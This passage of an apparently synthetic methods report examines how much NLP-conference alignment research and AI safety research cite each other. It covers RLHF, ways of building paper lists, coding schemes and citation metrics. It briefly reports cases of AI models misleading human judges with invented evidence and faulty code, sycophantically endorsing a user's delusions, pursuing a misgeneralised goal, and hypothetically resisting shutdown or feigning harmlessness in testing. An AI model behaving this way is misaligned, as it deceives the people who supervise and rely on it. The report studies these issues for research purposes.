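# How far alignment research at NLP conferences and AI safety research draw on each other

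## Two research communities that both work on "alignment"

*AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), a long survey of the field, opens by defining alignment as the effort to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems behave in line with human intentions and values. That definition is broad enough for two rather different groups of researchers to accept. One group studies language models and publishes at conferences on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. The other worries that AI systems far more capable than today's could escape human control, and it publishes mostly elsewhere. Both train language models on human preferences, often with the same algorithms, and both call the work alignment. It is much less clear how far they read each other's papers, borrow each other's methods or run each other's tests.

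### Who the two groups are

Most of the first group are computational linguists and machine-learning researchers at universities and companies. They publish in peer-reviewed conferences and journals that share an online library, the ACL Anthology. ACL stands for the Association for Computational Linguistics and is also the name of its annual conference. Related conferences include EMNLP, NAACL and EACL. The conferences also publish "Findings" volumes for papers that pass review but are not selected for the main programme. Below, "NLP venue" means any venue in the Anthology, including Findings.

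Authors submit papers for NLP conferences to a shared pool called ACL Rolling Review, where reviewers and an area chair assess them. Authors can then commit a reviewed paper to a particular conference, whose chairs decide whether to accept it. The front matter of ACL's *The 64th Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (2026) reports 12,148 submissions that year, of which 2,296 were accepted to the main conference and 2,163 to the Findings. Arase's (2026) call for papers, *2026 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing*, lists "LLM Security" (LLM is short for large language model) and "Ethics, Bias, and Fairness" as topics, but not alignment. The list is not exhaustive, but an author with a paper on preference training will probably submit it under a related topic.

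Researchers who publish alignment work at NLP venues want models that follow instructions, avoid toxic or unfair output, and suit people with different tastes and cultures. In this report, "NLP-venue alignment work" means papers at these venues that try to make a model's behaviour fit preferences, instructions, norms or values.

The second group starts from a fear. An early description of it comes from Sam Bowman, then an NLP researcher at New York University, who wrote a short guide for newcomers in September 2022. Sam Bowman (2022), in *AI Safety and Neighboring Communities*, described AI safety as the project of making sure that AI progress does not end in a civilisation-ending catastrophe. The argument in the guide runs roughly as follows:

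- Future systems may reason and plan much better than people do.
- Almost any simple goal, pursued hard enough, gives a system reasons to gather power and to stop people from switching it off.
- A system can know human values perfectly well and have no reason to act on them.
- It can also look harmless during testing, because it understands that it is not yet in a position to get what it wants.

The last step separates the two groups most. If it holds, good behaviour on a test is weak evidence about later behaviour, and a method may improve test scores without reducing the real problem.

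Bowman's list of core people and institutions included Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and Jacob Steinhardt, the companies OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and smaller organisations such as Redwood Research. Bowman also listed meeting places: the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for alignment researchers), the preprint server arXiv, private Slack channels, and informal events in Berkeley and Oxford. That list had no peer-reviewed conferences, but today it would include the big machine-learning conferences, along with reports that AI laboratories publish themselves and LessWrong, the forum that much of this community grew out of. "Safety-motivated alignment research" here means work whose stated aim is to stop capable AI systems from pursuing harmful or unintended goals, wherever that work appears.

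The guide is now a historical document. Bowman expected it to date quickly and called its list of names subjective. It describes half a dozen neighbours of AI safety, including effective altruism, the rationalist subculture, AI ethics and AI governance, but has no entry for NLP. The omission may not mean much, since Bowman was writing for people who already knew mainstream AI research and hardly needed a description of their own field.

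### How post-training works

A language model first learns to predict text, usually from a huge number of web pages. All later training is called post-training, and this is where the two groups' technical interests overlap.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows why a model needs post-training by comparing two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, before any post-training, names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and trivia about the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had post-training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms, and stops.

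Instruction tuning comes first. Developers continue the same next-word training, but on a carefully chosen set of questions with good answers, so the model learns to answer questions.

Then the developers collect preference data. One or more models produce two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. An example from Lambert could serve as such a pair. A user is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. Answer A calls the stress a normal reaction, suggests one quick run-through and a choice of one or two main points, and then tells the user to rest. Answer B tells the user to practise, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. If the person picks A, the developers record the prompt, with A as the preferred answer and B as the rejected one. The method is attractive because nobody has to write the ideal answer or define what makes one answer better than another.

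People cannot judge every answer during training, so the developers next fit a reward model, a second language model that reads a prompt with an answer and returns a single number, r. The usual recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5, the difference of 1.5 corresponds to a predicted chance of about 82% that a person prefers A. Training adjusts the scores across a large collection of pairs to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

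The last step is optimisation. The language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers normally subtract a penalty:

reward = r(answer) − λ × KL(new model, starting model)

KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have drifted from those of the model at the start of this step, and λ sets how heavily that drift is penalised. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates what people want. If training optimises the new model too hard against it, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, which Lambert calls over-optimisation. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, consists of collecting choices, fitting a reward model and optimising against it.

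RLHF now has many variations. Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model and trains directly on the preference pairs. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces human preferences with an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right. Lambert classes direct preference optimisation as a "direct alignment algorithm", a standard term in which "alignment" means little more than fitting a model to preferences. But Lambert also notes that an older idea of alignment motivated the invention of RLHF.

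### What "alignment" means in each group

In the sense closest to post-training, a model is aligned when its output fits what people prefer. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) reviewed 281 papers from the ACL Anthology and complained that "alignment" has become a catch-all term. They found that one common approach treats alignment as optimisation for preferences and uses people's ratings as a proxy for the values behind them. Not all NLP researchers are content with this approach. A call for papers that ACL posted for a 2026 workshop on "pluralistic value alignment" criticises existing studies for dealing mostly with generic safety or a single core value, even though human values are diverse.

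In the safety usage, a model is aligned when it has no dangerous goals that its designers did not intend, even in situations nobody tested. Ji and colleagues give an example from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent learns to collect a coin at the end of each level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end of the level anyway. The agent had kept its skill but learned the wrong goal, and its training scores would not have revealed this. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) describes alignment research as a leading strand of AI safety, resting on the contested belief that aligning systems with human values can avert a loss of control. The paper analyzes 94 alignment papers and describes the question of whose values are meant as still under-examined.

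Many papers use "alignment" in a sense somewhere between these two, and some never define it. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of 172 papers, describes their definitions as diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing.

The difference still has practical consequences, because a model can pass one group's test and fail the other's. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, produced such a model with an ordinary training method. They used RLHF to train a seven-billion-parameter language model to answer questions about long passages and give an argument for each answer. One of their reward models was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote for the better of two answers. They then hired 35 people to judge answers the model gave before and after RLHF. The judges could read the passage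 and had three minutes per question.

After RLHF, the judges' approval of the model's answers rose by 9.4 percentage points, but correctness barely changed. The model had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence and to make consistent arguments for false conclusions. The judges accepted 46.7% of the wrong answers as right before RLHF and 70.2% afterwards. A second experiment, with computer programs, had a similar result. Approval rose by 14.3 points, while the model had learned to write faulty code that still passed the judges' own simple tests.

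RLHF worked by the standard of human preference, but it also unintentionally made the model better at getting its mistakes past the people who supervise it, which is a problem by the safety standard. The result's significance is limited because the models were small, the judges were hurried, and a wrong answer about a reading passage endangers nobody. An NLP researcher who scored the answers against the official key would also have caught the problem, but the key existed only because the experimenters chose tasks that come with one. Safety researchers are mostly worried about tasks where nobody knows the correct answers and human approval is the only available measure.

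Something similar happened in a widely used product in April 2025, when an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o so sycophantic that it endorsed a user's claim to be both "god" and a "prophet". Lambert attributes this to preference data, which can give too much weight to being supportive and too little to being accurate.

### Venue and motive are separate

Publication venue is a poor way to tell the two groups apart, because where a paper appears varies independently of why it was written.

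Bowman, for example, has a doctorate from Stanford's NLP and linguistics groups, led an Alignment Research Group at New York University from 2022 to 2024, and now works on technical AI safety at Anthropic. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) argued that NLP researchers too often play down their field's successes, which makes it harder to prepare for the effects of later advances. In a forum post sharing the draft, Bowman described the paper, which reads like advice on good scientific practice, as an attempt to introduce general NLP researchers to AI risk, and planned to submit it to ACL. The paper could therefore be classified as NLP research by its venue or as AI safety research by the purpose stated in the post.

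The same post records Bowman's impression, from conversations at ACL conferences, that a large majority of active researchers did not know the arguments about AI risk or saw no link to their own work. However, Ji and colleagues report that 36% of NLP researchers surveyed in 2022 believed that AI could cause a catastrophe this century on the scale of all-out nuclear war. Believing this does not mean choosing research projects because of it, but an NLP affiliation is a poor guide to what someone thinks about the risks.

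Companies make the two communities even harder to separate. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were on Bowman's list of safety institutions, and all three build commercial assistants, which need post-training for ordinary reasons. The paper by Wen and colleagues has authors from Anthropic and four universities. Some reviewed conferences outside NLP also invite both kinds of work. AAAI's *Call for the Special Track on AI Alignment*, for a general AI conference held in 2026, refers to understanding the risks of increasingly capable systems, and the first topic on its list is modeling a diverse set of human preferences.

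### What to look for

How far the two groups draw on each other depends on whether they cite each other, use the same training methods, and run each other's evaluations, which are the tests researchers use to judge a model.

Citations don't always show whether researchers use each other's work. Researchers may use a widespread method without citing its source or even knowing where it came from, and a paper may cite a test in its introduction but never run it. Reference lists also need some checking. The chairs of ACL 2026 rejected more than 100 accepted papers just before publication after finding that they cited literature that does not exist.

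There is little direct evidence on the first question, and no published study appears to have counted citations between exactly these two groups. The closest large study, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences, five of them NLP venues. It also describes two communities that disagree about what alignment means, but they are AI safety and AI ethics (the study of present harms such as social bias), and NLP conferences publish work from both. The study examined co-authorship rather than citations, and it excluded preprints, where a good deal of safety-motivated work appears.

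## Deciding which papers belong to which side

Counting citations between the two groups requires a list of papers for each, and reasonable people draw up very different lists. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 conference papers, 14,605 of them from NLP venues, and compared the results with Roytburg and Miller's labels for the papers that both studies covered. The labels largely matched for ethics, but not for safety. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety, Silva and Oduro classed only 27.3% as safety, with 31.0% classed as reliability and explainability and 32.1% as general machine learning.

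Roytburg and Miller define AI safety broadly enough to include robustness, while Silva and Oduro reserve the term for research on misalignment, misuse and loss of control in highly capable systems. Neither definition is wrong, but they produce different lists of papers, and a citation count would probably differ between the two. Choosing the papers therefore deserves as much care as counting the citations.

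### Ways to build a list

The simplest rule is to take every paper from certain venues. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024), a position paper, started this way, with 34,190 papers from named conferences on human-computer interaction, NLP and machine learning. Anyone can repeat such a selection, and it suits the NLP side because the venue is part of that side's definition. It works badly for safety research because forum posts and laboratory reports don't appear in proceedings. The choice of tracks within a venue also affects the selection. Silva and Oduro took only main-track papers, which left out the large Findings volumes.

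A keyword search can cover many venues, but it finds only papers that use the expected words. Roytburg and Miller wrote lists of 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model check the matches. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* illustrates how much a search can miss. Searching and screening produced 128 papers. The reviewers then inspected 75 more from the bibliographies and found 44 of them relevant, so the search had missed about a quarter of their 172 papers. It may have missed more, since they stopped after one round of checking bibliographies. Reading papers in full also helps. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) did this with their sample and added keywords that the original authors had left out.

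Selecting by author or institution can find safety work that doesn't use the usual vocabulary. But people move, as Bowman did, and institutions such as OpenAI publish on many topics. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) therefore combined a list of companies and universities with a keyword filter, which left 1,178 papers. This method still misses safety researchers at institutions outside the list.

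A citation snowball starts from a few well-known papers and follows the citations. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* collected the 576 papers that cite any of four influential works and kept 94. That is a sensible way to find papers for close reading, but it would badly bias a citation study. All four starting papers came from OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic. The sample leaves out any NLP paper that cites none of the four, and a researcher would need those papers to detect a gap between the two fields.

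Software can also group papers by similar wording. This sometimes turns up topics that nobody thought to search for, though a person still has to decide what each group is about. An expert's hand-picked list has few wrong entries, but it reflects what that expert reads and goes out of date once the expert stops adding to it.

### The NLP side: from 37,260 entries to 281 papers

The most useful list of NLP-venue alignment work comes from Dönmez and Falenska, who combined venue, keywords, clustering and reading:

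1. They downloaded the 37,260 entries in the ACL Anthology from 2022 to early August 2025.
2. They kept papers that matched at least two of seven words or word stems: "align", "value", "moral", "feedback", "reinforc", "prefer" and "sociotech". That left 1,089.
3. Software sorted those abstracts into 20 topics and a mixed remainder. Dönmez and Falenska removed ten topics that were clearly about something else, such as medicine or code generation, which left 790 papers.
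4. Three master's students in computational linguistics read the 790 titles and abstracts and found 497 papers with an alignment focus.
5. The students judged that 291 of the 497 addressed social aspects and the other 206 were purely technical. Ten of the 291 dealt with images or other media as well as text, and without them the final corpus has 281 papers.

Some of the published numbers are inconsistent, though this doesn't change the final corpus. The main text gives 37,260 as the number of English abstracts, but the appendix shows that only 34,135 entries had one. The appendix also lists 373 papers as removed in the third step, but the sizes of the ten removed topics add up to 298, which fits the 790 papers that remained.

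Requiring two keywords was a reasonable compromise. "Align" alone appears in 3,344 abstracts, many of which have nothing to do with preferences or values. But the search can miss a paper on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), which may mention only "attacks" and "refusals" and so lack the second keyword. Dönmez and Falenska acknowledge that their search may under-represent work that uses different terminology. They also searched only English abstracts in the Anthology, so their findings describe one community, not alignment research in general.

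The 497 papers are a better starting point than the 281 for a comparison with safety research. The 206 technical papers fall outside Dönmez and Falenska's subject, but one would most expect the two groups to borrow from each other in papers on training algorithms. The topics that software removed are also worth rechecking, because one of them, with 27 papers, covered agents and sequential decision-making, which safety researchers care about a great deal.

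The students' agreement rates are informative as well. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, compares how often two people agree with how often they would agree by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On the first 50 papers, the students averaged 0.55 on whether a paper was about alignment at all. They discussed their disagreements, got clearer instructions, and averaged 0.80 on the next 50. For the social aspect, the average rose from 0.57 to 0.73. So even people trained in the field needed practice to agree on what "alignment" covers. They then labelled the remaining 690 papers individually, apparently with one student per paper, so a second student didn't check most of the final labels.

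### What those 281 papers study

Dönmez and Falenska used software again to sort the final corpus into ten topics:

| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Bias, truthfulness and stereotyping | 45 |
| RLHF, reward models and human feedback | 39 |
| Preference data and optimisation | 36 |
| Jailbreaks, red-teaming and harmful behaviour | 32 |
| Value theory and value datasets | 28 |
| Personalisation and personas | 25 |
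| Moral beliefs and moral psychology | 22 |
| Multilingual and cross-lingual training | 21 |
| Factual accuracy and consistency in dialogue | 17 |
| Cultural alignment | 16 |

The two topics on feedback and preferences make up the largest block, with 75 papers. These papers are mostly about how to train a model on preferences that differ between people or that conflict, such as those for helpfulness and harmlessness.

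The 32 safety papers are about making a model refuse harmful requests, even when users try to trick it. Researchers measure success with collections of harmful prompts, often taken from earlier datasets without checking whether the standards fit a new population or use. This work overlaps with safety-motivated research on misuse, but it is far removed from the worry that a model might behave well in testing while pursuing some other goal. The word "safety" in an NLP paper is therefore weak evidence of a safety motive in the sense used here.

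Even the number of safety papers depends on how they are sorted. When the students labelled each paper's target by hand, they marked 62 papers as "safety", nearly twice as many as the software put in its safety topic. The students could give a paper several labels, while the software gave each paper exactly one topic, and many papers deal with safety alongside something else.

The students' most common label was "underspecified", which they gave to 69 papers (about a quarter of the corpus) whose abstracts didn't make clear what the model was supposed to be aligned to. A paper may be clearer than its abstract, but Dönmez and Falenska found the same vagueness when they closely read the papers on values, morals and culture. Some of those papers relied on an established theory from psychology or philosophy and measured models with its questionnaires. Others used "values" for whatever they could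 optimise or detect, including preference ratings, lists of rules and patterns in a model's internal activity. This vagueness probably also makes it hard for readers to tell why a paper is trying to align a model.

### The safety side: a map from 2022

No equally careful list exists for safety-motivated research. In the closest attempt, *Researching Alignment Research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) collected forum posts, papers and other material for a project at AI Safety Camp, a volunteer research programme. They started from a bibliography from early 2020 and added articles from other reading lists or on their own judgement. They were strict because they wanted as few irrelevant papers as possible.

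Their forum summary, *A Descriptive, Not Prescriptive, Overview of Current AI Alignment Research* (2022), explains how they mapped the field. They took the two largest sources, the Alignment Forum and arXiv, and used a language model for scientific text to turn each title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, so that articles on similar subjects got similar lists. A clustering algorithm then found five groups. Kirchner and colleagues named them after skimming the articles and looking at who wrote them:

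- Agent alignment concerned systems that act in an environment, usually after reinforcement learning.
- Alignment foundations tried to clarify basic concepts for present and future research.
- Tool alignment concerned systems that turn an input into an output, with language models as the main example.
- AI governance dealt with politics, economics, military matters and ethics.
- Value alignment tried to work out what people prefer and to stop AI systems from acting against it.

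The foundations group contained most of the field's seminal work but had little connection with the more applied research on agents and tools. The group's work came from relatively few people and appeared mostly on the Alignment Forum. A study that left out the forum would have missed much of what safety researchers then regarded as central.

The project also shows that a hand-picked list can mislead. Its first graph had alignment papers on arXiv declining after 2020. This surprised the team, who traced it to their reading lists, most of which dated from 2020 or earlier. They then trained a classifier to distinguish alignment articles from other articles that alignment articles cite, and ran it over arXiv's general AI category. When they added the papers it identified, the graph showed rapid growth instead. A citation study built on the original list would have missed most of the recent papers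 and might have reported a change in record-keeping as a change in the field.

Even the corrected dataset would be unsuitable for a comparison with NLP. arXiv has a separate category for computational linguistics, and the classifier would have missed safety-motivated papers listed only there. Kirchner and colleagues also acknowledge other possible biases. Forum posts and arXiv papers have different formats, which may affect the clustering. Researchers may not publish on some important topics because they consider the information dangerous, and counting articles favours questions that are easy to write about.

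The map is also out of date. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024), which reviewed literature up to January 2023, still used the five groups and put the alignment of language models under tools. Language models now do long tasks as agents, so a single product can be both an agent and a tool. The foundations group has also shrunk, at least at conferences, where Silva and Oduro found that work on the theory of agents fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025.

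A present-day list of safety work has to draw on preprints, laboratory reports and forum posts, with a person checking the stated aim of each one. Silva and Oduro counted 2,182 conference papers on safety from 2020 to 2025, and only 28 were mainly about scheming and deception, controlling untrusted models, testing for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. These are core worries of the safety community, so researchers evidently publish most of their work on them outside conferences.

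### Cases that are hard to classify

"Alignment" had other meanings in language research before it had this one. In machine translation, word alignment means matching the words of a sentence to the words of its translation. Cross-lingual alignment often means training a model to represent the same meaning in similar ways across languages. Neither concerns values, but some papers combine the senses. For example, Dönmez and Falenska's corpus includes an ACL 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues on multilingual "safety alignment", which is about a model's behaviour in several languages. A workable rule is to count a paper as alignment research if its goal is to change or measure how a model behaves, judged by some preference, instruction, norm or value. This rule includes Zhao and colleagues' paper but excludes papers that only match words across languages.

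Many papers exist in two versions. Roytburg and Miller's study, for example, came out as a preprint in December 2025 and in conference proceedings in July 2026. Databases may treat the versions as separate works, which would split the paper's citations and could put one version on each side's list. Careful reviewers also miss duplicates. Dönmez and Falenska's bibliography lists the same 2024 paper by Zhou and colleagues twice. The remedy is to merge versions by title and authors, count citations to any of them, and record every venue and date. If any version appeared at an NLP venue, the merged paper counts as an NLP-venue paper.

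Safety-motivated papers at NLP venues are harder to classify because they belong to both groups, and a coder can't identify them by title alone. Judging by its title, *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (Zhan et al., NAACL 2024), which is in the corpus, could be motivated by concern about criminals, the security of a commercial product, or the general weakness of post-training as a safeguard. The coder has to read the introduction, and sometimes even that isn't enough, as with *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, whose purpose Bowman explained in a forum post. The safest course is to put papers that meet both definitions in a third group.

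The paper on InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained with RLHF in 2022 to follow instructions, could belong to either side. One could count it as safety research because Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, both on Bowman's list of core safety people, were among its authors. *Researching Alignment Research* cites it as alignment research, and *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* uses it as one of its four starting papers. But following written instructions is also an ordinary NLP goal, and the paper's training method became standard in NLP. It appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, so the venue doesn't settle which side it belongs to.

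The classification of a single paper can change the result if many other papers cite it. Suppose an NLP alignment paper has ten references to works on the two lists, and two of them are on the safety side, including InstructGPT. Its cross-citation rate is 20%. If InstructGPT is moved to the NLP list, the rate drops to 10%, although the citations are the same. A few other famous papers on RLHF raise the same problem, so the result should be calculated three times: with these papers on the safety side, on the NLP side, and left out.

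### Coding venue and motive separately

Most of these difficulties become manageable if coders record where a paper appeared and why its authors wrote it as two separate facts. A short coding sheet is enough:

| What to record | Options | How to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Venue | NLP venue; other conference or journal; only a preprint, report or forum post | Merge all versions first |
| Alignment content | Yes; no | Does the paper try to change or measure model behaviour against a preference, instruction, norm, value or intended goal? |
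| Safety motive | None; side remark; one of several aims; main aim | Read the abstract and introduction, and copy out the sentence that supports the choice |
| Motive stated elsewhere | Yes; no | Note forum posts or interviews, but keep them apart from the paper's own text |

The scale for motive follows Silva and Oduro, who scored how central safety or ethics was to each paper and dropped the papers where it was only a side note. Motive was their least reliable label. When a second language model scored a sample of the papers, it agreed with the first on 85% of them. Because most papers passed the test, the two models would have agreed about 72% of the time by chance, so kappa was only 0.46. Kappa was 0.83 when the same two models sorted papers by subject, which suggests that it is much easier to judge what a paper is about than how much its authors care about a particular risk.

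A human judge sided with the study's main model in 29 of 34 disagreements over motive. The judge was one of the authors and worked alone from titles and abstracts, so Silva and Oduro couldn't report whether two people would have agreed. A study of the NLP–safety divide should use two independent human coders and publish both kappa and the raw agreement rate, separately for alignment content and for motive.

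The coders also need to label many of the same papers. Silva and Oduro compared their two models on 454 papers, and the 95% confidence interval for kappa on motive still ran from 0.30 to 0.61. With about 500 papers on the NLP side and perhaps as many on the safety side, two people could each read every paper in a few weeks. They should then count citations twice, first using only papers whose main aim is safety, then using all papers that have safety among their aims. If the two results differ widely, the count depends more on the definition of a safety paper than on researchers' citation habits.

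## Counting citations between the two sides

Once every paper has a label, counting citations is mostly routine. For each paper on either list, one looks up its references, keeps those that are also on a list, and records the direction of each citation. The harder tasks are deciding how many citations to expect between the groups and finding reference lists complete enough to trust.

### Matching references to papers

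The same paper can be cited in many forms, so it helps to start with one record per work that holds all its identifiers: its DOI (the permanent number that publishers register for a document), its arXiv or Anthology number and, for a forum post, its web address. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) pooled 141,710 papers from five sources in this way. DOIs were sparse for papers from general machine-learning conferences, which is a problem here because InstructGPT appeared at one. Almost all the papers did have an identifier in Semantic Scholar, a free search engine for research papers that also records citations.

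When identifiers fail, a program can compare titles. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Huang, 2026) built a citation network of submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Huang accepted a match when two titles scored at least 0.85 on a scale of shared words and the years differed by no more than two. A measure like this can wrongly match a short title with a longer one that contains the same words, so it helps to compare an author's surname too.

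Some bad matches are easy to spot because an older work appears to cite a newer one. An online discussion called *Older works referencing newer works* looks at a 2020 journal article that cites "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The article's metadata gives no DOI for that reference, and Google Scholar lists around 70 versions of the paper, so a program can easily pick one uploaded years later. Citations that run backwards in time are worth listing because many of them will be mistakes.

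Each pair of citing and cited papers should count once, even if the citing paper mentions the reference several times. Papers that meet both groups' definitions should have their own row and column or be left out of the main count. Somebody should check a few hundred randomly chosen references by hand to see how many the program missed in each direction.

### The two-by-two table

The results fit in a small table. The numbers here are invented:

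| | Citations to NLP papers | Citations to safety papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From NLP papers | 3,600 | 400 | 4,000 |
| From safety papers | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Total | 4,100 | 900 | 5,000 |

The cross-citation rate is the share of a group's citations in this table that go to the other group. It is 10% for NLP papers (400 of 4,000) and 50% for safety papers (500 of 1,000). Pooling the two directions gives 18%, which hides the difference, so a study should report the two rates separately.

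Homophily is the share of all citations that stay inside a group: (3,600 + 500) / 5,000 = 82%. It would be high even if nobody cared which group a paper came from, because most of the citing papers are NLP papers, and so are most of the papers they could cite. The 82% therefore doesn't show by itself that the two groups rarely draw on each other's work.

### How many citations to expect

The usual baseline keeps the totals in the table and assumes that a paper's group has no effect on which group it cites. NLP papers make 80% of the citations and receive 82% of them, so by chance 0.80 × 0.82 = 65.6% of citations would run from NLP to NLP. Another 0.20 × 0.18 = 3.6% would run from safety to safety, so 69.2% would stay within a group. The observed share is 82%, which is higher than chance, but the divide is much smaller than that figure alone suggests.

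The same calculation works for a single cell:

expected citations = (citing group's total × cited group's total) / all citations

The expected number of citations from NLP papers to safety papers is 4,000 × 900 / 5,000 = 720. The actual number is 400, so the observed-to-expected ratio is 400 / 720 = 0.56. In the other direction, the expected number is 820 and the ratio is 0.61. Safety papers are therefore about as far below expectation as NLP papers, even though half their citations go to NLP, because NLP papers receive 82% of all citations in the table.

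Several other measures each summarise the whole table in one number. In the formulas below, H is the observed homophily and E is the homophily expected from the totals.

| Measure | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Homophily | H = citations within groups / all citations | 0.82 |
| Expected homophily | E = sum over groups of (share of citations made × share received) | 0.692 |
| E-I index | (citations between groups − citations within groups) / all citations | −0.64 |
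| Modularity | H − E | 0.128 |
| Assortativity | (H − E) / (1 − E) | 0.42 |

The E-I index (external minus internal) runs from −1, when every citation stays inside a group, to +1, when every citation crosses. It always equals 1 − 2H, so it has the same weakness as homophily. Modularity subtracts what the totals predict, but its maximum also depends on the totals, and here it could not exceed 0.308. Newman's *Mixing patterns in networks* defines the assortativity coefficient for this kind of table, and it corrects for this limit. The coefficient is 0 when the groups mix as the totals predict and 1 when no citation crosses. Its formula has the same form as Cohen's kappa for agreement between coders.

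None of these summaries shows the two citation directions separately, so the pair of observed-to-expected ratios is the most useful result to publish. Assortativity is convenient for comparing years or studies.

### Null models

The expected values above are the simplest null model. More realistic ones come from scrambling the real network many times and measuring each copy. Roytburg and Miller built two kinds for their co-author network, using 1,000 scrambled copies for each, and both can also be used for citations.

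A label shuffle randomly reassigns the labels "NLP" and "safety" among the papers without changing any citations. A degree-preserving rewiring randomizes the citations instead. It repeatedly picks two of them, say A citing B and C citing D, and swaps their targets, so that A cites D and C cites B. After many thousands of swaps, who cites whom is random, but every paper still has as many references and citations as before. In the invented example, rewiring would give about 720 citations from NLP to safety, give or take 11, which is far above the observed 400. With thousands of citations, almost any real difference will be statistically significant, so the size of the ratio is more informative than its p-value.

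The choice between the two models also affects what counts as a gap. Rewiring preserves each paper's popularity, so if few people cite safety papers, the expected number of citations to them is low. A label shuffle ignores both popularity and the length of reference lists, so the expected number depends only on how many papers each group has. Suppose the two groups in the example have equally many papers. The expected number for each of the four cells is then about a quarter of the 5,000 citations, or 1,250, and the observed 400 is only 0.32 times that, compared with 0.56 under rewiring. Both figures are correct, but the lower one also reflects how few citations safety papers receive from anybody and how many citations NLP papers make. The higher one excludes both effects and shows how far NLP authors neglect safety papers in particular. A study should give both figures, with the length of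 each list.

### What one famous paper can do

Now suppose that a single famous safety paper drew 250 of the 400 citations from NLP and 50 of the 500 from other safety papers. It could be something like InstructGPT, which one could put on either list. Here is the count with the paper on the safety side, without it, and with it on the NLP side (leaving its own references aside):

| | Safety side | Left out | NLP side |
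|---|---|---|---|
| NLP papers' cross-citation rate | 10.0% | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| NLP to safety, observed / expected | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Safety to NLP, observed / expected | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Homophily | 82.0% | 86.2% | 86.0% |
| Assortativity | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

Without the paper, the ratio from NLP to safety falls from 0.56 to 0.31, while the ratio from safety to NLP hardly changes. Much of the apparent interest in safety research was interest in this one paper, and quite possibly in the training method it describes. Deciding whether to count a single paper as safety research can therefore affect the result more than thousands of ordinary citations, and can make the relationship look lopsided instead of even.

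The standard error does not show this. One of Newman's methods estimates the error by leaving out each citation in turn and adding up how far the coefficient moves. For the invented table it gives an error of about 0.016, which suggests that 0.42 is a very precise estimate, but leaving out one paper moves the coefficient by 0.09, more than five times as much. The method treats every citation as an independent measurement, and 300 citations to the same paper are not independent. A better error estimate leaves out or resamples whole papers, with all the citations they make and receive.

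The average can also obscure how citations are spread over the citing papers. *Multiscale mixing patterns in networks* (2017) illustrates the general problem with five networks, each with 40 nodes and 160 links. All five have an assortativity of exactly 0 but completely different local patterns. Likewise, 400 citations from NLP to safety could come from 400 papers with one each, or from 20 papers with 20 each. The second pattern would mean that a small group reads safety research and everyone else ignores it. The share of NLP papers that cite at least one safety paper is easy to calculate and distinguishes these cases.

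### Links without a direct citation

Two papers can have a lot in common although neither cites the other. Bibliographic coupling links papers that cite the same earlier work. A common way to measure its strength is:

coupling = shared references / √(references in A × references in B)

If an NLP paper has 40 references, a safety paper has 90, and they share 12, the coupling is 12 / √3,600 = 0.20. Co-citation links two papers, A and B, when a later paper cites both. Its strength is the number of papers that cite both, divided by √(citations to A × citations to B).

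Coupling suits recent papers because their reference lists are complete at publication. It would show, for example, that an NLP paper and a safety paper on over-optimisation drew on the same literature. Co-citations accumulate over years and show which papers later readers regard as related, whether or not the original authors did.

Both measures overstate the links between papers unless they are corrected. Many papers on language models cite the Transformer paper, so sharing that reference is almost no evidence that two papers are related. One remedy is to give a shared reference less weight the more papers cite it. Surveys cause a similar problem for co-citation, because a single bibliography of 500 works creates 124,750 co-cited pairs. It is best to leave surveys out, or to give each pair less weight when the bibliography is long. A comparison between groups again needs a null model, since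 papers from any two areas of AI research will have some shared references or co-citations.

Even then, coupling is weaker evidence than a citation, because two groups can draw on the same sources without reading each other.

### Dates, self-citations and laboratory reports

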